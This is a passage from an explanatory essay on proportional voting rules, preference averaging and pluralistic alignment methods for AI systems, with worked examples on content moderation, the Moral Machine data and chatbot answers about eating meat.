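Sequential Phragmén adapts a method that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing members of parliament. Each decision creates one unit of load, which falls on the people who approve it. The rule spreads that unit so as to keep the highest load among them as low as possible, and anyone whose load is already above the resulting level takes none. It then picks the option for which this level is lowest:

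level of option c = the smallest value of (1 + total load of S) / |S|, over all sets S of people who approve c.

People who have often got their way carry more load, so they need more support to win again.

In the moderation example, a win adds 1/60 to each member's load in the largest group, 1/30 in the middle group and 1/10 in the smallest. The table shows loads in sixtieths, and ties go to the larger group.

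| Case | Level if the 60 win | Level if the 30 win | Level if the 10 win | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | the 60 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | the 60 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | the 30 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | the 60 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | the 60 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | the 30 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | the 60 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | the 60 |
| 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 | the 30 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 6 | the 10 |

The result is 6/3/1, and everyone ends with the same load. A lottery that picks one person at random for each case would give the same split on average, but the group of ten would have a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of winning none of the ten cases.

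The Method of Equal Shares gives every voter a budget of 1 unit of money, and each decision costs n/T, which is 10 units here. An option's supporters pay for it as evenly as their remaining budgets allow, and the rule picks the option for which the largest individual payment is smallest. The 60 can buy a case for a sixth of a unit each, so they win the first six cases and run out of money. The 30 then buy three cases at a third of a unit each, and the 10 spend their whole budgets on the last one. The final split is again 6/3/1, but if the forum closes after six cases, the split is 6/0/0, whereas Sequential Phragmén would have given 4/2/0.

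Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) picks the whole sequence of decisions that scores the most points. Each voter contributes 1 point for the first decision she approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. In the moderation example, the sixth case for the group of 60 adds 60 × 1/6 = 10 points, as do the third case for the group of 30 and the first for the group of 10. A seventh case for the 60 would add only 8.6 points, a fourth for the 30 would add 7.5, and a second for the 10 would add 5. Moving a case from one group to another would therefore lower the total, so 6/3/1 wins here too. These sums of fractions grow much like a logarithm, so PAV closely resembles Nash welfare for decisions that can't be divided.

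In harder cases the three rules part ways.

| Rule | Must know in advance | Weak PJR | PJR | Weak EJR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | nothing | yes | yes | no | no |
| Method of Equal Shares | the number of rounds | yes | no | yes | no |
| PAV | all options and votes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Sequential Phragmén can give a group less than its share when the group's members also agree with voters outside it. Suppose that in each of ten rounds three voters approve options a and b, four approve a and c, two approve b and c, and one approves only b. The rule alternates between a and b. Six voters approve c in every round, so Weak EJR requires that at least one of them approve at least six of the ten decisions, but each of them approves only five.

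The Method of Equal Shares fails when a group agrees in early rounds but not in later ones. Suppose 70 of 100 voters agree throughout ten rounds, while the other 30 agree for seven rounds and then each want something different. The 70 win the first seven rounds because they can split the cost of each decision among more people. The 30 still have all their money, but each now supports a separate option that costs ten times her budget. The rule stops, and the usual ways of filling the last three rounds give those to the 70 as well. The 30 get nothing, although PJR entitles them to two decisions.

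PAV has no such gaps, but it requires every future vote as input. It is also hard to compute for large problems, although a faster version, which changes one decision at a time as long as the score improves enough, still satisfies EJR. The need for future votes is the greater obstacle for an AI system that must answer before those votes are cast. Chandak and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Edith Elkind and colleagues that no rule can satisfy EJR without the future votes, even if the number of rounds is known. As of March 2025, it was still unknown whether a rule could satisfy Weak EJR with no advance information.

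Deciding without knowledge of future rounds can also make the outcome less efficient. Suppose seven voters face seven rounds. Five always want b, while the other two agree on a in the first two rounds and on nothing afterwards. Sequential Phragmén and the Method of Equal Shares choose b in the first five rounds, then give one round to each of the other two voters. Choosing a in the first two rounds and b in the last five would have left the five just as well off and given the other two voters two decisions each instead of one. PAV selects this sequence, and its results are always Pareto efficient.

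Proportional rules need not lower average satisfaction much. Chandak and colleagues collected anonymised ballots from 15 counties in California and Colorado, in which the same people voted on many offices and ballot measures at once. Their data for Shasta County, California, covered 41 voting districts, with an average of 32 issues and 1,682 voters per district. The actual method gives each contest to the option with the most votes. On these ballots, PAV spread satisfaction more evenly than that method, and average satisfaction was almost as high.

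### Averaging people's values favours the majority

When an AI system makes thousands of decisions, people cannot vote on each one. One alternative is virtual democracy, in which a model learns each person's preferences and votes on their behalf. The best-known data come from the Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot avoid hitting someone. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu et al., 2017) used 18,254,285 such comparisons from 1,303,778 people, who saw 13 dilemmas per session.

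They described each possible outcome by a list of numbers, such as how many people of each kind would survive. For each person, they fitted a preference vector, a list of the weights she seems to place on those numbers. An outcome's score is the weighted sum of its numbers. They averaged the vectors to combine everyone's preferences, so that the car would choose the outcome with the higher score under the average.

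Averaging does not give each group a proportional share of decisions, even though 30 per cent of the people supply 30 per cent of the average. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed this in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* by measuring how often each side wins when a majority and a minority disagree, assuming that everyone within a group agrees.

The geometry is simple. Only a vector's direction affects its rankings, because doubling all the weights doubles every score. How someone ranks two options depends on whether the difference between them points towards her vector or away from it. If differences are equally likely to point in every direction, two vectors separated by an angle of φ degrees rank a random pair of options the same way with probability

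1 − φ/180.

Vectors at right angles give the same ranking for half of all pairs, and opposite vectors for none.

Suppose a 70 per cent majority and a 30 per cent minority want opposite things. The weighted average of their vectors is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the majority's vector. Because it points in the majority's direction, it ranks every pair as the majority would, and the minority never wins. When the angle between the two groups' vectors is smaller, the minority wins some disputes, but always fewer than 30 per cent. The table also includes the angular mean, an alternative to the arithmetic mean.

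| Angle between the groups | Disputed pairs the minority wins, arithmetic mean | Disputed pairs the minority wins, angular mean | All pairs ranked the minority's way, arithmetic mean | All pairs ranked the minority's way, angular mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 28% | 30% | 76% | 77% |
| 120° | 21% | 30% | 47% | 53% |
| 150° | 13% | 30% | 27% | 42% |
| 170° | 4% | 30% | 10% | 34% |
| 180° | 0% | 30% | 0% | 30% |

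The minority gets less the more the groups disagree, and less still if people misstate their values. Feffer and colleagues find that the majority can choose its report so that the average of all reports points exactly where the majority wants, whatever the minority reports. Whenever both groups settle on fixed reports that neither would change, the majority wins every dispute.

Chandak and colleagues tested a different way of using the Moral Machine data in an experiment they first released in 2023. Thirteen answers are too few to model one person well, so they fitted one model for each of the 197 countries with more than 100 responses and let each model cast one vote. For comparison, they trained a single pooled model on 100 responses from each country. They created 100 rounds with 100 options each, drawn from the 500 options on which the country models differed most. Each country's model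 approved its favourite option, and the pooled model chose the option it scored highest.

The pooled model made the same choice as a plain popularity vote in 84 per cent of the rounds, so including equal numbers of responses from every country had not made it a blend of their views. Five proportional rules, including the three above, produced much more equal satisfaction across countries and raised satisfaction for the country at the 25th percentile. When the options were random, the country models mostly agreed, so any voting rule had less disagreement to resolve.

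The countries in the experiment are simulated. Luxembourg's model has the same vote as India's, and the models' own predictions determine both the votes and the measured satisfaction. Chandak and colleagues warn against using such models to automate moral decisions. But the finding about pooling matters beyond this experiment, because developers commonly train a language model's reward function on comparisons pooled from everyone.

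### One scoring rule for every case

The voting rules achieve proportionality by keeping track of which groups have won before. The same post might stay up on Monday and come down on Tuesday because the loads have changed. A user whose post came down could reasonably object that the difference had nothing to do with the post.

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, ask what is possible if the system must use one fixed preference vector for every case, so that everyone can see which weights apply. The system repeatedly receives a batch of m items, such as charities waiting for donated food, and ranks them by score. People with the same vector form a type, and type i makes up a fraction αᵢ of the population. A rule satisfies long-run individual proportionality if, for every type,

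(average share of pairs ranked as type i would rank them) / αᵢ ≥ 1.

The lowest of these ratios is the rule's proportionality level. A type with 30 per cent of the population should therefore have at least 30 per cent of pairs ranked in the order it prefers, averaged over many batches. The arithmetic mean can have a level of zero, as the example of exactly opposed groups shows.

The angular mean always reaches at least 1 under a condition discussed below. While the arithmetic mean minimises the weighted sum of squared straight-line distances to people's vectors, the angular mean minimises the weighted sum of squared angles. With two groups at an angle φ, let the collective vector lie ψ degrees from the majority's. The 70/30 case then requires the smallest value of

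0.7ψ² + 0.3(φ − ψ)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives ψ = 0.3φ. If the groups are almost opposite, the collective vector lies about 54° from the majority's and 126° from the minority's. It therefore ranks about 70 per cent of pairs (1 − 54/180) as the majority would and about 30 per cent as the minority would.

Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any number of types and features, the angular mean is never more than (1 − αᵢ) × 180° from type i's vector. If it were farther from some type's vector, another vector, on the far side of that type's own, would have a smaller sum of squared angles, which contradicts the definition of the angular mean. No formula gives the angular mean directly, but standard search methods that start from the arithmetic mean usually find it.

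The angular mean can give the minority its 30 per cent by ranking posts on a feature that hardly matters to either group. Suppose two groups disagree only about whether a news feed should put long or short posts first, and neither cares more than a trace about a post's age. The arithmetic mean ranks by length, as the majority wants. The angular mean gives length a weight of cos 54° = 0.59 and age a weight of sin 54° = 0.81, so age counts for more than length. This works much like a lottery, because the difference in age happens to tip the order towards the minority in 30 per cent of pairs. The same two posts always appear in the same order, which meets the requirement of a fixed rule, but neither group would give age as a reason for that order.

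The guarantee also depends on the strong assumption that the distribution of items is spherically symmetric, meaning that it looks the same in every direction from the centre. Measuring independent features as population percentiles spreads the items evenly through a cube, which is not spherically symmetric, although Baharav and colleagues suggest that such items naturally satisfy the assumption. In the news feed, if all the posts are equally old, they differ only in length and the majority wins every pair. However, the angular mean stayed proportional in simulations with several less symmetric distributions, so the assumption may often be stricter than necessary.

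A similar difficulty arises within a single batch. Long-run proportionality allows the minority to do badly in one batch and well in the next. One could instead take the ratio of the worst-served type in each batch and require these ratios to average at least 1. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed vector can guarantee this for any batch size of three or more, even when every type's claim comes to a whole number of pairs. Sometimes all the items differ almost entirely along one line, as the equally old posts do, and then two opposed types cannot both get anything. The shortfall shrinks roughly with the square root of the batch size, so it matters most for short lists.

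### Results on three datasets

Baharav and colleagues compared five rules on vectors fitted to 137 people's answers to the Moral Machine, 404 people's views on who should receive a donated kidney, and 19 people's views on how the charity 412 Food Rescue should distribute food. Three of the rules were the two means and the geometric median, which minimises unsquared distances. The other two, Borda and Proportional Sequential Borda, hold a new vote for each batch. Borda gives an item more points the higher each person ranks it. Proportional Sequential Borda repeatedly takes the Borda winner and then reduces each person's voting weight according to how much they contributed to that win.

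On the original data, all five rules did about equally well. People mostly agreed, with an average angle between two vectors of 21° for the Moral Machine, 57° for kidneys and 62° for food. The arithmetic and angular means were less than 1.2° apart in every dataset. A designer facing disagreement this mild has little reason to worry about which rule to use.

To sharpen disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features in each dataset that spread people's vectors furthest apart. The proportionality levels over 2,000 simulated batches of ten items were as follows.

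| Rule | Food | Kidneys | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Geometric median | 0.7 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Angular mean | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Borda | 1.7 | 11 | 4.5 |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 5.7 | 76 | 30 |

Among the rules with a fixed vector, only the angular mean passed every test. Borda did better than the angular mean on two of the three datasets, but it often fell below 1 on small samples of people chosen from widely separated clusters, while the angular mean never did. Proportional Sequential Borda did much better than the fixed-vector rules, so a designer who insists on a fixed vector gives up a lot.

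The levels are less impressive when converted into pairs. Each of the 404 people in the kidney data has a claim to only a quarter of one per cent of pairs, so at a level of 3.3 the worst-served person has just 0.8 per cent of pairs ranked her way. Under Proportional Sequential Borda, the worst-served person gets about 19 per cent. The angular mean's guarantee adds people's claims together only if their vectors are identical. Thirty people out of a hundred who want nearly the same thing therefore count as thirty types, each with a claim to 1 per cent. This makes the guarantee much closer to the individual standard than to the group standard, although it looks like the group standard in the two-group example.

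### What counts as a decision

All these guarantees depend heavily on which decisions are counted. Suppose every second case on a forum is spam that everyone wants removed, and in the remaining cases 70 per cent of users disagree with 30 per cent. Even if the majority wins every dispute, the minority approves of half of all decisions because of the spam. This is more than its 30 per cent share, and all four of Chandak and colleagues' standards are met.

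The rules produce this outcome. PAV gives little weight to further wins for the minority because it has already been satisfied in many rounds. Under Sequential Phragmén, the majority carries more load after winning a dispute, but the load from the next spam case falls first on the minority and brings everyone level again. The minority therefore gains no advantage in the next dispute from having lost the last one. If the disputes came one after another with no spam cases between them, the minority would win about three in ten. Chandak and colleagues warn that someone who controls the order of the cases can influence the result, and here placing one spam case after every dispute would be enough to do so.

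Baharav and colleagues recognise the same problem in their measure. They call the pairs on which both groups agree "free wins", and for two groups they also calculate each side's share of the disputed pairs alone. By this stricter measure, the angular mean gives the minority its 30 per cent at every angle in the earlier table. With many groups, however, at least one group disputes almost every case, so it is less clear which cases to leave out. Yet if a chatbot mostly answers questions about recipes and spreadsheets, a political minority would learn almost nothing from its share of all the answers.

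Counting decisions also treats them all as equally important. A minority with 30 per cent of the users could win thirty cases in a hundred, all of them about page layout, while the majority decided every case about harassment. Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting issues by importance or letting voters state utilities, since some issues may be critical to a particular minority. This would help, but people could then exaggerate how much an issue matters to them. Even when voters only state which options they approve of, they can gain by misreporting, and no proportional rule of this kind can fully prevent it. Someone can hide her support for an option that will win anyway, so that the win is counted only against its other supporters and she has a stronger claim in the next dispute.

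Decisions are also not always independent. Klassen and colleagues point out that an earlier choice can limit what is physically possible later, so a system may have to plan ahead to satisfy everyone in turn. A city that builds a car park this year cannot give the same land to supporters of a public park next year. Some preferences also concern the sequence itself. If one diner wants dessert after the main course and another wants it first, they cannot express that disagreement by voting on a single course. Chandak and colleagues reply that when decisions come one at a time, voters can change their approvals in response to earlier outcomes. That deals with some forms of dependence, but it cannot undo an irreversible choice.

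Finally, there have to be enough decisions to share. Over ten rounds, a group with 9 per cent of the voters has no guaranteed claim, because its share is less than one whole decision. Over a hundred rounds, it has a claim to nine. Content moderation, ranking search results and distributing donated food easily involve that many decisions. But Bachmann and colleagues also want stakeholders to have a say in whether a developer should build a system at all, and that decision may come up only once.

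## Giving each group its share of a model's answers

Thousands of people may ask a chatbot the same question, so its developer can divide the answers to that single question among groups with different views. Suppose the question is whether it is wrong to eat meat, and that 60 per cent of the population the chatbot serves think it is fine, 30 per cent think it depends on how the animals lived, and 10 per cent think it is always wrong. One proposal is that the chatbot should express these views in 60, 30 and 10 per cent of its answers, respectively.

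Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as the population is, and Overton-pluralistic if its response covers every reasonable answer. The second name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers may restrict the answers further, for instance on safety grounds.

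A distributionally pluralistic chatbot would tell about 60 users in 100 that eating meat is fine, and would not have to mention the other views. An Overton-pluralistic one would explain all three views to all 100 users. Sorensen and colleagues mainly recommend the first kind of model for simulating a population, for example to try out a survey before real people take it. They suggest the second kind for giving advice.

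### Whether a full answer leaves anything to divide

A chatbot can mention every view in one answer, but readers have limited patience, so it still has to divide the space among the views and put one first. In a 200-word answer covering three views, equal treatment gives each about 67 words, while proportional treatment gives them 120, 60 and 20.

The developer must also decide which views to include. If the threshold is 5 per cent support, a view that 4 per cent of people hold never appears, whereas sampling would give it one answer in 25. If the threshold is too low, the chatbot may create a false balance between strong and weak positions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, although they note that language models had difficulty doing this in 2024. A user could then learn the 60/30/10 split from a single answer, which she could not do from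 one sampled view.

Even this will not satisfy a group that finds another view abhorrent and does not want it to appear at all. It also does not help an automated moderator, which has to choose one action.

Another option is to show several answers and let each user pick. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) ask how likely a random user is to find an answer in a set of k that she likes at least as much as any single answer a rival model might give. The highest probability that can be guaranteed for every population is k/(k + 1), which is a half for one answer, three-quarters for three and nine-tenths for nine. Drawing more answers from a conventionally trained model may add little, because they can all be versions of the answer the majority prefers.

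### Picking a person at random

The simplest way to sample answers in proportion to views is the lottery from the moderation example, which picks one person at random and follows her wishes. Voting theorists call this a random dictatorship.

This method is strategyproof, the economists' term for a method under which nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences. If the lottery picks her, an honest report gets her favourite answer, and if it picks someone else, her report has no effect. In 1977 Allan Gibbard proved that, where people may rank the options in any order, a strategyproof method that respects unanimous wishes has to be a random dictatorship.

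Designers of language models may have more strategyproof rules to choose from. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a model that repeatedly chooses between two options, each described by a list of features. Each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. They prove that random dictatorship and a separate majority vote on every choice are both strategyproof in this setting. Resistance to misreporting is therefore a reason to prefer random dictatorship to averaging people's reports, but it does not favour proportional sharing over majority rule.

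Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model, answering partly at random, can give everyone the same expected utility as the random dictatorship, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. The developer therefore does not need a separate model for each person. The match holds on average over all the questions the model will face, so the split on any one question may differ from the groups' shares.

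Random dictatorship ignores how much people care. Suppose 90 people slightly prefer answer A and 10 people strongly prefer answer B. Compared with a coin toss, each of the 90 gains 1 from A and loses 1 from B, while each of the 10 gains 20 from B and loses 20 from A. Always giving B yields a total of 10 × 20 − 90 × 1 = 110. Random dictatorship gives A nine times in ten, for an expected total of −88, which is worse than the coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues find much smaller losses in four real datasets, on kidneys, food donations, the Moral Machine and language-model answers, because none of them has this pattern of preferences. But some of the 2,387 annotators of the language-model answers would have done better under a model that chose at random.

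A random dictatorship also never selects a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Suppose two equal groups each value their own side's answer at 1, the other side's at 0 and a balanced answer that sets out both views at 0.8. Each group's expected value under a random dictatorship is 0.5, so always giving the balanced answer would be a Pareto improvement.

### Estimating the groups' sizes

Ordinary RLHF can start with roughly the right proportions and then lose them. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer answer y to answer z, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. A model that samples answers with the formula's probabilities gives y 60 per cent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, on average over all questions, models of this type serve people as well as picking a random annotator for each question would. But a model that maximises the score gives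 y every time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that even a majority of 50.1 per cent would then get its preferred answer every time.

A proposed method called population-proportional alignment gives each group a share of the model's answers that matches its share of the population. A group is everyone with the same favourite answer. This is difficult because developers often have only anonymous comparisons of two answers at a time, which do not show how large each group is.

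Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair formed from answers A, B and C. Half might rank the answers A, B, C and half C, B, A, so that nobody ranks B first, or half might rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, so that nobody ranks A first. Both cases produce the same pairwise comparisons, so no method that uses only these data can reproduce a random dictatorship.

They do, however, set an upper limit on each group's size. Everyone whose favourite is answer i prefers it to every other answer. The group therefore cannot be larger than the percentage who prefer i to j, whichever other answer j is. The limit is the lowest of these percentages:

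bᵢ = the minimum, over all other answers j, of P(i preferred to j).

Kim and colleagues give each of the M answers a probability proportional to its limit, bᵢ / (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_M). For the question about meat, suppose the 60 and the 30 both rank "always wrong" last, and the 10 rank "it depends" second.

| Answer | Preferred to "fine" | Preferred to "it depends" | Preferred to "always wrong" | Limit | True share | Share of answers |
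|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | – | 60% | 90% | 60% | 60% | 54.5% |
| It depends | 40% | – | 90% | 40% | 30% | 36.4% |
| Always wrong | 10% | 10% | – | 10% | 10% | 9.1% |

The limits add up to 110 per cent, so every group gets at least 1/1.1, or 91 per cent, of its proper share. A developer can calculate this guarantee without knowing the true shares.

The guarantee is weaker when annotators split evenly on every pair. With three answers, at least one must have a probability of a third or less, yet half the people may have it as their favourite. That half would then get at most two-thirds of their fair share. With M possible answers the limit is 2/M, so with 100 answers no method could guarantee groups more than 2 per cent of their fair share in every population.

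Kim and colleagues set four axioms. Moving an answer up in people's rankings must never make the model less likely to give it. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the model must favour it. They call this Pareto efficiency, but it is weaker than the earlier sections' version because it does not rule out a lottery that everyone likes less than a compromise. Each group must get at least a stated fraction α of its proportional share. Finally, the amount a group can gain by misreporting must be limited. Under their method, a group with a share w of the population can never raise the probability of its favourite answer above (w + 1)/2, which is 65 per cent for a group of 30 per cent.

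The actual gains are usually smaller than that limit. In the meat example, the 60 could pretend to prefer "always wrong" to "it depends". This lowers the limit for "it depends" from 40 to 30 per cent, and the split becomes 60/30/10. The 60 gain 5.5 percentage points by lying, and the lie happens to produce the true shares.

Proportional answers also conflict with always choosing the Condorcet winner, the answer that beats every other in a majority vote, which is "fine" in the example. Kim and colleagues let the developer choose a compromise by making each answer's probability proportional to bᵢ × e^(βbᵢ). At β = 0 this is the original method. At β = 10, "fine" gets about 92 per cent of the answers, and its share approaches 100 per cent as β grows.

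They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In the film test, the win rate is how often people prefer the recommended film to one picked at random. In the other tests, it is how often they prefer the trained model's answer to the original model's. The last column gives the worst-served group's share of the answers divided by its share of the population. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward function.

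| Test | Method | Win rate | Worst-served group's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Films | NLHF | 77% | 0 |
| Films | Proportional (β = 0) | 60% | 0.49 |
| Favourite colours | DPO | 86% | 0.00 |
| Favourite colours | Proportional (β = 0) | 62% | 0.09 |
| Answers by level of expertise | DPO | 77% | 0.13 |
| Answers by level of expertise | Proportional (β = 0) | 76% | 0.14 |
| Answers by style | DPO | 85% | 0.38 |
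| Answers by style | Proportional (β = 0) | 84% | 0.50 |

In the film test, the method gave every group at least about half its share, but its recommendations won far fewer comparisons. The limits on group size averaged 19 per cent. Kim and colleagues consider this usefully tight, but the true shares of 20 films must average 5 per cent.

The language-model results are weaker evidence. Even with the proportional method, the most under-represented colour appeared less than a tenth as often as its support warranted. The improvement for expertise was tiny. In the expertise and style tests, another model, GPT-4.1, supplied the comparisons and classified the answers. Kim and colleagues call the results initial evidence.

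### Several reward functions

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep disagreement in the training process by learning several reward functions, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the functions that prefer the first have a total weight equal to the fraction of annotators who prefer it:

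Σⱼ αⱼ × [1 if rⱼ(y) > rⱼ(z), otherwise 0] = the fraction who prefer y to z.

Here αⱼ is the weight of reward function rⱼ. The developer trains one model on each function. The chatbot can then sample a model according to the weights, show the user every model's answer, or let her choose a model.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, but a few reward functions can come close. One way to build a set is to pick k annotators at random and use one function for each. If a fraction p of all annotators prefer y to z, the average squared error on that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). Some set of eight functions must therefore have an average squared error of at most about 0.03. Real annotators do not provide complete reward functions, so Halpern and colleagues train the functions one after another, each on the error left by the earlier ones.

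They tried this on four datasets, in which the majority's share averaged between 63 and 84 per cent. Two to four functions were enough to match the annotators' splits better than any single function that always takes a side. That is a fairly easy standard to beat, because such a function has to treat a 60/40 split as 100/0. A Bradley–Terry function does not have this limitation if a developer reads its outputs as percentages.

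A set of functions that matches annotators' preferences on every pair of answers can still misrepresent their favourites. In the example of even splits, two equally weighted functions, one ranking the answers A, B, C and the other C, B, A, are perfectly calibrated even if half the annotators like B best. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that overcoming it would require richer data, such as rankings of several answers.

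They also show that developers can remove functions with extreme views with only a limited loss of calibration. Doing so may deny a small group its share. In the meat example, the function for the 10 per cent disagrees with a random person on 80 per cent of pairs, while the best possible function disagrees on 20 per cent. A developer who removed any function with more than three times the lowest possible disagreement would leave the 10 per cent with no share.

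For highly contested or sensitive issues, Halpern and colleagues often consider a neutral answer or a refusal safer than calibration. This limits the proposal considerably, since these are the questions on which groups most want their share.

### Sharing a single answer

A developer could let several models write one answer together, instead of giving whole answers to different groups. Peters (2024), in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests making one model for each member of a committee and having the models vote on every token (a word or fragment of a word). A model might approve every token it gives more than a certain probability. A proportional rule such as Sequential Phragmén would then choose the token, and the models would vote on the next one.

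The main difficulty is that words depend on one another. A model with a small weight may win the vote to begin a sentence and lose control before it ends. Peters also imagines a model told to add as many emojis as possible. If it loses the first few hundred votes, it may stop voting for them, because an emoji would now look out of place. Voting on whole sentences would avoid broken ones, but two models would rarely propose the same sentence, so the vote would seldom reveal any agreement. Running many models at once is also expensive. Peters presents the idea as a proposal and hopes others will build prototypes.

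### Claims and lotteries

Proportional sampling also has a philosophical defence. In 1990 the philosopher John Broome proposed that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that whether someone has been treated fairly therefore depends on how others have been treated. If two people have equal claims to money, each should get half. If they have equal claims to a single kidney, Broome thinks a lottery gives each a kind of substitute satisfaction in the form of an equal chance. If their claims are unequal, a weighted lottery can give the stronger claim a better chance without ignoring the weaker one.

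AIH Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, applies this theory to AI alignment. It starts from Iason Gabriel's idea that AI systems should follow principles chosen by a fair process. The speaker argues that because people disagree about values and have claims of different strengths, both the process and the resulting system should respect claims in proportion to their strength, which requires some randomness. The case for randomness is stronger because AI systems operate at scale and many organisations tend to use similar ones. If twenty employers screen applicants with the same model and no randomness, one low score can exclude someone from all twenty jobs.

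The abstract doesn't name the speaker, who was probably Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics. She was on the programme of AIH Lab's *The Philosophy of AI* (2025), a workshop in Hong Kong on Gabriel's work, and AIH Lab lists a talk there whose title starts with the same words. Her closest published argument, in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* (2025), addresses a different problem. It uses Broome's theory to criticise decision thresholds. If a bank lends only to applicants who score at least 70, someone with 69 gets nothing, although her claim may be almost as strong as that of someone with 71. Vredenburgh argues that a lottery would sometimes be fairer, and rejects the view that lotteries are only for breaking exact ties.

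*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024) extends the case for lotteries to jobs, welfare benefits and medicines. Part of the case is that models make mistakes, and MIT News describes a weighted lottery whose randomness depends on how uncertain the model is. That reason applies poorly to the question about meat, because people would still disagree if the model made no mistakes. The argument from claims does apply, provided people have a claim to hear their own view from a chatbot, or to have others hear it.

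Broome's theory implies that a group's chance should match its size if everyone's claim is equally strong, but not in general. Suppose a forum's moderator must decide whether to allow a word that insults ten of the forum's 100 members, and each of the ten has a claim three times as strong as each other member's. The ten then have 30 of the 120 units of claim, so their favourite policy should get a 25 per cent chance.

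### Before and after the draw

A lottery can be fair before the draw and still leave people with very unequal results. How much this matters depends partly on how often the system draws. If 10,000 people ask about eating meat and the chatbot makes a separate draw for each, close to 1,000 of them will read that eating meat is always wrong, so the group that holds this view gets almost exactly its share of the answers.

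However, each user sees only one draw. She may not know there was a lottery, and may take the answer for the chatbot's considered judgement. The lottery also favours the majority if users want answers that fit their own values. A user's chance of getting such an answer equals her group's share, so it is 60 per cent in the largest group and 10 per cent in the smallest. Across all users, 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46 per cent get an answer they agree with, whereas always answering "fine" would satisfy 60 per cent. Proportional sampling is therefore easier to defend as a way to share influence over what the public hears than as a way to serve the people who ask.

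When an AI agent takes a single irreversible action, there are no other outcomes to average it with. If the agent picks at random between building a car park and keeping a garden, the losing side gets only the chance it had of winning. Defenders of lotteries reply that the chance was still worth having. The economist Peter Diamond made a similar point against Harsanyi in 1967. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum gives the same score to handing an indivisible good to one of two equally deserving people and to tossing a coin for it, yet the coin toss seems fairer. This is a good reason to toss a coin when the claims are equal and nothing better is available, but a weaker one when a compromise, such as a smaller car park, would give both sides most of what they want.

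Sorensen and colleagues warn that a distributionally pluralistic model will repeat harmful opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. If one person in a thousand wants the chatbot to encourage violence, a strict lottery would make it encourage violence in about a thousand of every million conversations. The researchers suggest limiting the lottery to reasonable answers, but then a group's share depends first on whether the developer considers its view reasonable.

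### Questions with a correct answer

If 30 per cent of people believe the wrong candidate won an election, a chatbot should not name the wrong winner in 30 per cent of its answers. Proportional sampling is also a poor way to combine judgements about facts. If three models each give the right answer 70 per cent of the time and err independently, following the majority is right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for picking one model at random. Peters therefore expects that majority rule might work better than a proportional rule for reducing false statements.

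In practice, it is hard to tell from training data which questions have a correct answer and which depend on values. An annotator may prefer an answer because it is correct or because it reflects her values, and a comparison does not record the reason. Peters cites studies in which annotators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, only 63 to 77 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent of annotators overlook an error in a proof, a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions will give 30 per cent of its weight to functions that prefer the faulty proof.

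Sorensen and colleagues would call an answer correct, rather than merely reasonable, if someone can conclusively verify it or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. The second test is risky, because an overwhelming majority can be wrong. Many questions have both a factual part and a moral part. For example, a chatbot can give every user the same correct answer about how chickens live on a particular farm. It can then use a lottery, or an answer that sets out several views, only for the question of whether it is wrong to eat them.

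## Serving the worst-off group first

Under the 6/3/1 split, the ten forum members who want posts left alone lose nine cases in ten. If the moderator maximises total utility, they lose every case. Egalitarians hold that the strength of a person's complaint depends on how badly she fares, however many others share her position. Most people can put up with losing a case because they expect to win another. Someone who always loses gets nothing in return for accepting the system, so she has a stronger complaint than people who win less often than they would like. A designer who accepts this argument should improve the worst-off group's position first, as maximin and leximin do.

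### Groups that lose under averaging

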